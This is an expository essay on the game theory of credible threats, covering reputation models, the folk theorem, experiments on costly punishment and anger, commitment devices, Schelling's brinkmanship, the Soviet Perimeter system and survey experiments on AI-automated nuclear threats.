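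The subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but as if cooperative borrowers were more common than the experimenters had made them. Camerer and Weigelt explained this by a "homemade prior": subjects arrived believing that about 17 per cent of borrowers would repay even when their payoffs favoured defaulting. If targets in the demand game believed there was a 17 per cent chance that the threatener liked to punish, they would comply with as few as three rounds left.

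Later experiments supported the theory less well. When other researchers repeated the lending game with the same payoffs, they found much the same behavior. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behavior shifted in a direction the theory did not predict. The homemade prior estimated from the first experiment did not fit the new results either.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain-store game with one monopolist facing a different entrant in each of eight periods. In any single period, weak monopolists earned more by letting the entrant in, while strong ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought every entrant in the early periods, even in sessions where the experimenters had created no strong monopolists.

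That behavior contradicts Selten's induction, and a homemade prior could explain it, since entrants may suspect that some people enjoy fighting regardless of their payoffs. But Jung and colleagues also rejected several specific predictions of Kreps and Wilson's model. The experiment supports the general claim that people fight early when more entrants are still to come, but it gives much less support to the exact calculation behind the threshold *b*^*n*.

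### When nobody knows which round is the last

The induction also fails if the players cannot identify a last round in advance. A protection racket may expect to stop one day without knowing which shop will be its last.

In such games, economists value future payoffs using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of receiving 1 in the next round. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both. A payoff of 1 in every round, starting with the next, is worth δ/(1 − δ) today.

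Suppose a threatener plays the demand game again and again, and everyone expects the following. Targets comply as long as the threatener has punished every refusal so far. If it ever lets one pass, all later targets refuse, and it never punishes again. After an unexpected refusal, the threatener can punish, which costs 1 now but preserves a payoff of 5 in every later round. Punishing is better if

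5δ/(1 − δ) > 1,

which means that δ is greater than 1/6. Each target also does best by complying, since refusing would bring −6 instead of −3. If the threatener lets a refusal pass, no later target has reason to comply, so the plan holds together at that point too. The threat is credible in this game even though everyone knows that the threatener dislikes punishing. In Kreps and Wilson's game, with its fixed number of rounds, a discount factor below the same value of 1/6 makes a weak threatener give in at the first refusal.

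This equilibrium depends on shared expectations. In another subgame-perfect equilibrium, every target expects the threatener to leave refusals unpunished, whatever it has done before. Punishing a refusal would then not change what later targets do, so the threatener does not punish, and every target is right to refuse. Milgrom and Roberts note that with an endless supply of entrants it is trivial to find an equilibrium with a credible threat, and that there are many others.

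The folk theorem describes how wide the range is. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. A player's guaranteed payoff is the lowest average the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Roughly, according to the theorem, if the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than this guarantee can occur in an equilibrium. In the demand game, the target can always limit its loss to 3 by complying, and the threatener can always get at least 0 by never punishing. Equilibria between the same two parties can therefore range from nearly constant extortion to almost none. In one intermediate equilibrium, the target complies every second round, and the average payoffs are about 2.5 for the threatener and −1.5 for the target.

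The folk theorem shows that punishing can be rational when others will respond to it in the right way, but not that they will. It therefore gives a threatener no reason to punish unless the threatener has grounds for thinking its targets share the necessary expectations.

### Why the punisher carries out the punishment

The earliest version of the folk theorem used Nash equilibrium, so it allowed empty threats. Punishments are credible only if the players would lose something by failing to punish or gain something by punishing.

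Dilip Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, found a simple way to organise these punishments. His "simple penal code" specifies one course of play for punishing each player, which starts whenever that player departs from the current plan, even if that plan is itself a punishment. A player who fails to punish is therefore punished in turn, and an offender who does not go along with its own punishment goes back to the start of it.

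Abreu proved that a simple penal code can produce any pattern of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can, provided that the code gives each offender the worst payoff possible in any such equilibrium. Under a simple penal code, the punishment does not depend on how serious the offence was.

In the plan for the endless demand game, a target that refuses suffers one punishment, after which compliance resumes. A threatener that fails to punish faces refusals from then on and earns 0, the worst result it could have in any equilibrium. The threatener therefore punishes to avoid refusals in later rounds, and uses the past refusal only to identify whom to punish.

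### Would both sides prefer to start afresh?

The prisoner's dilemma shows a weakness in such plans. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

If the players know how many rounds there will be, the chain-store argument applies. As the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. Experimental subjects still often cooperate until close to the end. Models based on small doubts about payoffs predict that even beginners will cooperate early and defect near the end, but subjects first have to learn to cooperate and only later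 discover that they do better by defecting in the final rounds.

If there is no known end, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation. Both players cooperate until one defects, and after that both defect for ever. A player who defects gains 2 at once, by getting 5 instead of 3, and then loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. The loss is at least as large as the gain if

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,

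which means that δ must be at least 1/2. Carrying out the retaliation is no sacrifice for the victim. If the other player is going to defect, defecting brings the victim 1 and cooperating brings 0.

But retaliation is still bad for both players. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray (1989), in *Collective Dynamic Consistency in Repeated Games*, asked what happens if the players can talk after a defection. Under permanent retaliation, each can expect 1 per round. If they agreed to forget the defection and start again, each could expect 3. They have as much reason to cooperate as they had at the beginning, so it is hard to see why they would not agree to start again.

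If both players foresee this agreement, the retaliation no longer deters anyone. A player could defect, take 5, propose a fresh start and get 3 per round until it chose to defect again. This resembles the problem Schelling described, in which a threat has failed and both sides would like to undo the commitment. Here the players can drop the retaliation more easily, because it rests on a shared expectation that both would be glad to abandon rather than on a commitment.

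Farrell and Maskin therefore looked for equilibria in which no part of the players' plan is better for both players than another part, and called them weakly renegotiation-proof. Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test, because both players would rather return to the start of the plan.

A milder punishment passes this test. After a defection, the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, which gives the offender 0 and the victim 5. Both then go back to cooperating. If the offender refuses to cooperate in the punishment round, it must do so in the next round instead.

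A player who defects gains 2 immediately but loses 3 in the next round, when they get 0 instead of 3. Defecting brings no net gain if 3δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3 to deter defection. Players therefore have to be more patient than under permanent retaliation, where a δ of 1/2 was enough.

A player that has defected must also be willing to accept the punishment. It could defect again and get 1 instead of 0, but that would delay the return to cooperation by a round. Accepting is at least as good if 3δ is at least 1, so any player patient enough not to defect in the first place is also patient enough to accept the punishment.

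The offender would still like to start afresh immediately. The victim would not, because it gets 5 in the next round from the punishment and would get only 3 from a fresh start. The victim's gain makes the punishment robust, but also very different from punishment in the demand game, where the threatener loses by inflicting it.

If the same target meets the threatener repeatedly and complies in every round, both sides would gain by overlooking an occasional refusal. The threatener would avoid a loss of 1, the target would avoid a loss of 6, and compliance could resume as before. But a target that expected to be forgiven would refuse every time. The threatener can avoid this problem by normally asking for less. Suppose it demands compliance only in every second round, punishes a refusal once, and then requires an extra act of compliance in the next round, when it would otherwise have demanded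 nothing. It loses 1 by punishing but gains 5 a round later, so it would reject an offer to forget the refusal if δ is greater than 1/5.

The objection is weaker when the threatener meets a new target each time. The threatener and the target that has just refused might both like to forget the matter, but future targets are not party to that agreement. If those targets treat leniency as a sign of weakness, the threatener loses later income by forgiving one refusal, so it has a reason not to forgive.

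### Whom the punishment has to reach

Later dealings can justify a punishment only if it changes someone's future choices. That may be the punished target, if it will deal with the threatener again, or other targets who hear about the punishment. Suppose *m* targets are still to come and punishing would raise each one's chance of complying by *x*. Ignoring discounting, the threatener's expected gain is 5*mx*, so punishing is worth its cost of 1 if *x* is greater than 1/(5*m*). With one target left, the increase must be more than 20 percentage points, but with 20 left, just over 1 point is enough.

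Later targets also have to know about the refusal and the punishment. If nobody else learned of a refusal, letting it pass doesn't harm the threatener's reputation, and only the target could learn from a secret punishment. But publicity can hurt the threatener if later targets hear that it punished someone who had complied.

This justification does not cover the last target in a series of known length. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak monopolist does not fight the final entrant, even if it has fought every earlier one, because no later entrants remain to deter. Punishing the last target would need another reason, such as a desire for revenge or a view of rationality like Gauthier's, on which an agent should carry out a threat that it was rational to make.

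## Why do people punish when it costs them and gains them nothing?

In some experiments, two strangers deal with each other once and anonymously, so neither can build a reputation and punishment brings no later benefit. Many people still give up money to hurt someone who has treated them badly.

### The ultimatum game

Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested share, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer offers 20 out of 100. Rejecting the offer costs the responder 20 and the proposer 80, and it can't improve an offer already made. The responder is in much the same position as a threatener whose demand has been refused. Backward induction predicts that responders will accept any positive amount and that proposers, foreseeing this, will offer as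 little as they can.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) tested this in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* with 21 pairs of people in Germany, who divided sums of 4 to 10 marks. Falk reports in a set of lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, that seven proposers offered half and that the average offer was 37 per cent. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32 per cent and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

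Thousands of experiments have followed. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that proposers typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, which responders almost always accept. The acceptance rate quickly approaches zero for offers below 20 per cent. Given how often responders reject low offers, a proposer who cares only about money does best by offering 40 to 50 per cent. The responders' readiness to punish therefore works like a credible threat, even though nobody has announced one.

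Some people reject low offers even when the stakes are large. In an American experiment that Falk describes, some turned down as much as $30 out of $100. In Indonesia, where annual output per person was about $670, responders were no less willing to reject offers when the sum was $100 than when it was $2.50.

Culture matters more. Falk also lists results from small-scale societies. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, proposers offered only 26 per cent on average, yet responders rejected just 1 of 21 offers. The Tsimané of Bolivia rejected none of 70, while the Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected 10 of 25, although the average offer there was 38 per cent. Henrich and Henrich found that most villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa accepted offers of zero, whereas every student in an American comparison group rejected them. These villagers did not punish even though rejecting a zero offer would have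 cost them nothing.

### Punishing after a threat

Responders in the standard ultimatum game cannot announce in advance what they will reject. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) used a game closer to the demand game. The first player can share $20 in a way that favours the second player, or grab $10 more for herself. If she grabs, the second player can accept what is left or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Sharing corresponds to complying with a demand, and grabbing to refusing it. The 294 participants played 20 rounds with changing partners, and in half the sessions the second player could send a message first. Each session had only seven to ten pairs, so participants met some partners more than once.

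In one version, sharing gives the first player $9 and the second $11, while grabbing gives them $19 and $1. Punishing a grab costs the second player $1. Without messages, second players punished 65 per cent of grabs. First players who grabbed would therefore have earned more on average by sharing, since grabbing pays only if the chance of punishment is below 10/19, or about 53 per cent. In another version, sharing gives $5 and $15, grabbing gives $15 and $5, and punishing costs the second player $5. Second players punished only 8 per cent of grabs in that version.

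The higher price is one likely reason for the drop. Another is that the second player has less to complain about, because sharing would have given him three-quarters of the money. So with threats in general, people may be much less willing to accept a loss to enforce a greedy demand than a fair one.

When second players could send messages, just over half of the messages contained a threat. In the simpler of the two games tested, second players punished 43 per cent of grabs after a threat and 18 per cent after other messages. People who already meant to punish may have been more likely to threaten, so this gap doesn't prove that making a threat causes people to carry it out. Across all the games, second players punished about 30 per cent of grabs whether or not they could send messages. But threats influenced the first players, who shared 66 per cent of the time after a threat and 46 per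 cent after other messages.

Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute the results to frustration, which they define as the gap between what a person expected to get and the best they can still get. The greater the frustration, the more the person wants to hurt the other player. In the demand game, a threatener that was sure of compliance expected 5 and can now get at most 0, so its frustration is 5. Punishment takes 6 from the target. In their model, that loss is worth 5 × 6 × *θ*, or 30*θ*, to the threatener, where *θ* measures how strongly frustration makes the threatener want to hurt the target. The threatener punishes if 30*θ* is greater than 1.

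A threatener that expected a refusal would feel no frustration and would let the matter pass. But when both sides expect the threat to work, a refusal frustrates the threatener and gives it a motive to punish. The expectation that a threat will work can therefore help make the threat credible.

### Punishing people who don't contribute

Groups of strangers punish too. In a public-goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes a typical version with four players, who each start with 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so a player gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps his 20 while the others contribute theirs, he ends up with 44 and they end up with 24. Players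 then see what the others contributed and can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran the best-known experiments on costly punishment. *Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* summarises laboratory and field studies and reports that most people will pay substantial amounts to punish those who contribute too little, even when they are anonymous and gain neither money nor reputation. It also cites brain studies that link such punishment to the brain's reward centres, which suggests that people find it satisfying.

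Researchers often call this "altruistic punishment", because the punisher takes a loss while the rest of the group benefits. But a player who contributes and leaves the punishing to others gets the same benefit without the loss. *When Punishment Pays* describes this as a standard puzzle about how punishment could have evolved, since non-punishers should do better than punishers. In the demand game, the threatener has no group that its punishment could help.

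### Do people want to hurt the other side or to protest?

A rejection in the ultimatum game both expresses anger and takes money from the proposer. The impunity game separates the two, because a responder who rejects the offer gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share.

In *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues report that 30 to 40 per cent of responders rejected unfair offers in this game, compared with 60 to 70 per cent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar when the proposer would never learn of the rejection, so responders gave up money without hurting anyone or sending a message. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that anger or moral disgust can make people disregard the immediate consequences of what they do.

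The experimenters could still have known who rejected what, so some participants may have been protecting their image. Ma, Li and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, removed this possibility for some of their 427 students in China. These students each went alone into a cubicle with an envelope containing 2 yuan, supposedly their share of 10. They took the money or left it in the envelope, then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. Under these conditions 31 per cent left the money, compared with 58 per cent when an experimenter was watching.

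Anger at unfair treatment cannot explain all of this, because 26 per cent of the students in the fully private condition said on a questionnaire that they would also turn down an offer of 9 yuan out of 10.

*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues, 2023) found that responders rejected 33 per cent of unfair offers when this cost the proposer money, but only 6.5 per cent when it did not, even though they reported feeling angrier in the second case. Proposers chose between an equal split and an 80:20 split without knowing whether a rejection would cost them money, so responders faced the same mix of offers in both cases. Most responders apparently wanted to change what the proposer received, and anger alone was not enough to make them give up their own money. However, each responder made 48 decisions, and a single unexpected insult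 may provoke a stronger reaction.

People also punish less when they have another way to show their feelings. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that restricting emotional expression can increase costly punishment in the ultimatum game. A threatener that could tell the target what it thought of the refusal might therefore be less inclined to punish.

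### Anger as a commitment

If anger makes people harm themselves, it is odd that it is so common. The American economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), proposed that anger is valuable because of how others respond to it. People have reason not to cheat someone who is known to get angry when cheated. The anger serves as a commitment to punish, so no penalty has to be arranged in advance.

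Frank applied this to nuclear deterrence, which works only if the attacker thinks the victim may retaliate even with nothing left to gain. According to a 1989 review of the book in The New York Review of Books, it can be rational to make ourselves disposed to act irrationally later.

Let *r* be the value that the threatener in the demand game places on revenge. Punishing is worth *r* − 1, so the threatener will punish if *r* is greater than 1. If *r* is 3, the threatener gets 2 by punishing a refusal and 0 by not punishing it. A target that knows this will comply, and the threatener gets 5. By Schelling's test, the announcement is then a warning.

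A threatener with an *r* of 3 would give up its revenge only in return for more than 2, unlike one that has bound itself to punish and regrets it.

### What the target has to see

The taste for revenge brings the threatener 5 only because the target knows about it. Suppose targets cannot tell vengeful threateners from others and know only that a share *s* of threateners is vengeful. They comply if *s* is above 1/2, the critical risk. Every threatener then gets 5, so the vengeful ones have no advantage. If *s* is below 1/2, every target refuses, and the vengeful threateners lose 1 each by punishing, while the others lose nothing. Revenge may still feel worth it to them, but they end up with less money, or less of whatever counts for survival, than the others.

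Now suppose that 20 per cent of threateners are vengeful, and that vengeful threateners look angry 80 per cent of the time while the other, harmless ones look angry 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 threateners, 16 vengeful ones and 8 harmless ones look angry, so an angry face means a 2/3 chance of punishment, and the target complies. Leaving aside the pleasure of revenge, a vengeful threatener's average payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1, or 3.8, and a harmless one's is 0.5.

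If the harmless threateners learn to look angry 30 per cent of the time, 24 of them look angry for every 16 vengeful ones who do. An angry face then means only a 40 per cent chance of punishment, so targets refuse. The harmless threateners get 0 again, and the vengeful ones lose 1 every time.

Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, describe an online ultimatum game over one dollar in which the proposer first saw a written demand and a short video of the responder. When the responder demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if she looked angry than if her face was neutral. When she demanded 50 per cent, which was believable anyway, her expression made no difference. This shows that people treat anger as a sign that someone means what they say. But the responder was an actress with a preset message, so the experiment also shows that faked anger can work.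 It doesn't show how often people who look angry in ordinary life would really punish.

The target may also have a taste for revenge. Frank opens his book with a massacre from the Hatfield-McCoy feud, as Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recounts, and treats the killing as self-defeating. If a punished target will retaliate and the threatener will lose *L*, punishing is worth *r* − 1 − *L*. When *r* is 3, a threatener that expects to lose more than 2 from retaliation won't punish, so its threat is no longer credible. A threatener too angry to consider retaliation would still punish, and would lose more by doing so.

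### Does wanting revenge give a reason to punish?

A threatener with an *r* of 3 acts rationally when it punishes, in the sense that punishing best satisfies its desires. But this does not refute the argument against punishing, which was about a threatener with no desire for revenge.

Frank himself distrusted the idea that wanting to do something is enough to make it rational, a standard almost any behavior would meet. In a passage that *Words Worth Noting* (2022) quotes, he objects that this standard would count someone as rational for drinking cyanide if the person felt a compelling desire to drink it.

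The New York Review of Books pointed out a related ambiguity in Frank's theory. Frank sometimes accepts the economists' idea that rational people calculate their own advantage, so that anger is irrational but useful. At other times he widens rationality to include having such emotions. On either reading, the theory gives an agent a reason to want a hot temper before it makes a threat, but it doesn't follow that an agent without a hot temper has a reason to punish after the threat has failed.

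The experiments don't supply that reason either. A threatener with an *r* of 0 could learn that 65 per cent of people would punish in its position, and it would still lose 1 and gain nothing by punishing. The evidence does affect the target's decision. A target facing a human stranger has good grounds to put the chance of punishment above zero, but it lacks those grounds if it faces an agent known to have no desire to punish.

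### Could the target deserve it?

Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, and that this is itself a reason to punish them, even without a future benefit or a desire for revenge. Immanuel Kant thought that even a community about to disband should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. If he was right, one premise of the argument against punishing is false, namely that a rational agent must always choose the act with the best effects.

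This helps a threatener only if the target did wrong by refusing. That may be true of someone who breaks a fair agreement, but a bank teller who refuses to give a robber money has wronged nobody. The penalty must also fit the wrong. In the demand game, the punishment deters only if it makes the target lose more than 3, and the target may not deserve to lose that much. It is also not obvious that the threatener is the right party to inflict the punishment.

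Even if the target has done wrong and the penalty fits, the retributivist still has to show that desert gives agents a reason to punish and doesn't just make punishment permissible. That reason must apply even to agents with no wish to see justice done, and it must be strong enough to outweigh the loss of 1 from punishing. If desert matters only to agents who already care about it, it works just like *r*.

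The widespread urge to punish is weak evidence that desert can justify punishment that gains nothing. In *Justine Effect*, Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues (2014) studied public-goods games in which players also punish the highest contributors, and nobody would say those contributors deserve it. A threat alone also cannot make the target deserve punishment, because announcing a penalty for refusing does not make refusal wrong. If refusing was already wrong, the target deserves punishment even without a threat.

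## Can a threatener bind itself in advance?

A threatener with no desire for revenge and no later targets to impress can still try to arrange in advance for punishment to follow a refusal. Armies have done something similar by cutting off their own retreat, as in Slantchev's example of Hernán Cortés, who beached his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers, with no way back, would fight as hard as they could. This is harder in the demand game because the threatener is tempted to do nothing, and it is difficult to make doing nothing impossible. The threatener can instead arrange to be penalized if it does nothing, or it can hand the punishment over to someone or something else.

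A commitment to punish refusal works only if the threatener makes it before the target decides, the target can verify it, and the threatener cannot undo it after a refusal.

### Putting a price on inaction

A threatener can stake its reputation by making the threat in public. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that the officials would risk their own posts if they settled for less than they had demanded. In the demand game, this works only if losing face would lower the threatener's payoff by more than 1, and if the people whose opinion matters to it learn both what it threatened and what it did. The method also fails if the threatener can find an excuse. For example, if the employer offers fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage, the union officials can accept less and deny that they backed down.

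A contract with a third party looks firmer, but the third party may agree to cancel it for a payment. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. But the third party collects nothing at that price, so the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet.

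The same thing can happen in the demand game. Suppose the threatener has agreed to pay a third party 2 if it doesn't punish a refusal. After a refusal, the threatener would rather punish and lose 1, so the third party expects to collect nothing and would gain by canceling the contract for 0.5. The threatener then loses 0.5 instead of 1, and the target avoids a loss of 6. All three prefer this to punishment, so a target that foresees the cancellation will refuse the demand.

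Schelling suggested making the third party hard to reach, or making bets with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. He also imagined firms that would take on such contracts and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. Such a firm would keep to the contract to protect its future business, so this remedy again relies on reputation, though the firm's rather than the threatener's.

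### Letting someone else punish

A threatener can also give the decision to an agent who loses nothing by punishing. Schelling notes that after a road accident, for example, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to think of its reputation in later cases. According to Slantchev, there were serious proposals during the Cold War to give the Germans direct control over NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe, because they could commit to using them against a Soviet invasion more credibly than the Americans could.

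A threatener that binds itself in advance changes the payoff of whoever makes the last decision. If an agent earns a fee for punishing and loses nothing by doing so, backward induction predicts punishment. But the target would pay almost 6 to avoid being punished, so it may be able to outbid the fee. The target may also doubt that the threatener has really given up control. Slantchev points out that a leader used to totalitarian government may not believe that Congress can tie an American president's hands. An agent chosen for its eagerness to punish also gives the target little assurance that complying will keep it safe.

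### Dividing the threat into small steps

A donor's threat to end all foreign aid over a small misuse of funds is hard to believe, because ending aid would hurt both sides. Schelling thought that threatening a small cut for each misuse would be more credible, and that if the recipient doubted the threat at first, a few cuts might persuade it without much damage.

Suppose the threatener divides the demand game into five equal parts. Each time the target complies, the threatener gains 1 and the target loses 0.6. Each time the threatener punishes, it loses 0.2 and the target loses 1.2. If the target refuses the first part, punishing is worth the loss of 0.2 if it makes the target comply with the other four, which together give the threatener 4. The threatener therefore has a reason to punish that it lacked when there was only one demand to refuse.

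However, the threatener would not punish a refusal of the fifth part, because nothing follows it, and by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game, it would not punish a refusal of any earlier part either. Slantchev finds the same result in a stylised exchange of Israeli land for Palestinian security measures, in which Israel does not take even the first step. Small steps therefore help only if the target is unsure of the threatener's payoffs or of which step is the last. The threatener must also be able to divide both the demand and the punishment.

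The target can use small steps too. In Slantchev's example, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tank brigades, and then closes the road to West Berlin. None of these acts is clearly the invasion that the United States has threatened to resist. So a threatener that has bound itself to one large punishment may never face a refusal large enough to trigger it.

### Why loopholes weaken a threat

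A loophole gives the threatener back the choice of whether to punish, and after a refusal both sides want the loophole used. If the target thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the threatener will find one, it puts the chance of punishment at 40 per cent. This is below the critical risk of 50 per cent, so the target refuses.

The target can help find the loophole. Schelling describes negotiators who argue that their opponent has misread its own commitment, for instance because a word like "productivity" has several meanings. He also gives a case in which nobody could have told whether a threat had been carried out. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, the postwar aid programme for Western Europe, declared that it would give more money to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet fixed the basic amounts, which would depend on judgment.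 A country could therefore never show that it had lost money or been let off, so the declaration was not very believable.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

In the demand game, any chance of punishment above 1/2 is enough, so the threatener could rely on a device that punishes refusals with probability 0.51.

The lower probability matters because a threat might fail. The message may go astray or, as Schelling adds, the target may be unable to comply. Suppose the threat works nine times out of ten, and that punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 60 instead of 1. A threat of certain punishment is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60, or −1.5, so the threatener is better off making no threat. With a 0.51 chance of punishment, the threat is worth 1.44.

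The threatener must not be the one who decides whether to run the lottery. After a refusal, running a lottery with a 0.51 chance of losing 1 is still worse for the threatener than not running it. A threatener that has only said it may punish can still choose not to, and the target can predict that it will make that choice. In what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance", the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control.

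Schelling had nuclear war in mind. If Soviet forces attacked in Europe, an American president might not want an all-out war, but a limited war could grow into one through a false alarm, a misunderstanding or an officer acting on delegated authority. Schelling called deliberately creating such a risk "brinkmanship". He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down, where no one standing on it can tell exactly when they will slip.

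This kind of threat can also start before the target gives a final answer and run until the target complies. Schelling imagined a black box with a roulette wheel inside that would spin once a day and might start a total war each time. Suppose such a box has a 10 per cent chance each day of inflicting the punishment in the demand game. If the target expects the threatener to switch it off after six days, the total risk is 47 per cent, and the target does better to wait. If the target expects it to run for seven days, the risk is 52 per cent, and the target does better to comply at once. A box that can be switched off therefore doesn't help a threatener that might lose its nerve within a week.

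A threat that carries only a risk of punishment is not discredited if the target holds out and nothing happens. Schelling compared this to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which gives nobody a reason to think the game is safe. A threatener that had promised certain punishment and then did not punish could not attribute the outcome to chance.

How much a gamble of this kind helps the defender depends on the payoffs. Slantchev works through a crisis in which a defender does not know whether the attacker is weak or tough. A weak attacker backs down only if resistance brings a risk of war above 80 per cent, and a tough one never does. Without the gamble, the defender would give in whenever it put the chance of a tough attacker above 80 per cent. The gamble raises that limit to 83 per cent. At that point the defender will accept a risk of war of up to about 82 per cent, so it would run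 an 81 per cent risk, which is enough to deter a weak attacker, but would not choose certain war. If the chance of a tough attacker is 90 per cent, the defender will accept a risk of only 44 per cent, which is too low to deter even a weak one.

### Perimeter

Automation seems to solve several of these problems at once. A machine has no stake in the outcome, so it will punish after a refusal if it is programmed to. Trade policy has a mild example. Slantchev notes that many countries have procedures that automatically raise tariffs on imports subsidised by another government.

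The best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation is a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Blair (1993) brought it to public attention in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, published in The New York Times. He reported that Soviet engineers devised it in the 1970s, out of fear that a sudden attack would kill the country's leaders and paralyse its missile forces. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the launches were an exercise of the secret system, though they looked like an ordinary test.

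*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the Soviet system worked. Once someone had activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it assumed the leaders were dead and gave a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch.

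On this account, a person still made the last decision. Blair, however, described warheads that would launch automatically. Former Soviet officials interviewed by an American defence contractor disagreed about whether a fully automatic trigger had been deployed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) summarise their testimony in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored such a trigger but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that it had been deployed, for activation only in a crisis.

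If an officer did decide, he was in much the same position as a threatener after a refusal, because Perimeter made sure he could retaliate but gave him no reason to. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, describes a single man with a launch button in a hidden bunker.

The Soviet system also failed the condition that the target can verify the commitment, because it was kept secret. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s, later called the secrecy "utter stupidity" because the system could deter only an enemy that knew about it (West Hawaii Today, 2012). The system still had a use, since it could have ordered a launch after the country's leaders were dead.

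### Do automated threats work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find a nuclear threat more convincing when a computer would carry it out. They ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their predictions in advance. Two sampled the British public and the third sampled Members of Parliament.

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other he has announced that an artificial intelligence system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they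 have also confirmed that the system is on.

Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and how likely it was to use one by accident even if NATO held back. They also said whether Britain should join in crossing the line. In the first two experiments, each person read one version of the threat. The MPs read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

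| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date and size** | September 2023, 800 people | February 2024, about 1,060 people | October 2024, 117 people |
| **Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat** | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 per cent in both versions |
| **Support for crossing Putin's line** | Lower with automation | Slightly lower, not statistically significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
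| **Estimated chance of an accident** | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first public sample, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it, depending on the version. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would make people feel more threatened by Russia, more willing to spend on defence and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons, but they found no significant effect on any of these.

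The wording of the first experiment may have contributed to its result. Participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later experiments because a real system might include an override. Without that sentence, automation still made the threat more believable to the public, but it no longer clearly affected their willingness to back down.

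The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. In theory, automation makes a target back down by making punishment more likely, but the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking punishment was more likely. In the demand game, the target's choice would not change if its estimate of that likelihood stayed the same. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the inconsistency and offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

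The 39 per cent estimate is also low for a threat that was supposed to be automatic. If the MPs had fully accepted that a computer would launch, their estimate should have been close to 100 per cent. They apparently doubted that the system would work as described, or that Putin had given up control.

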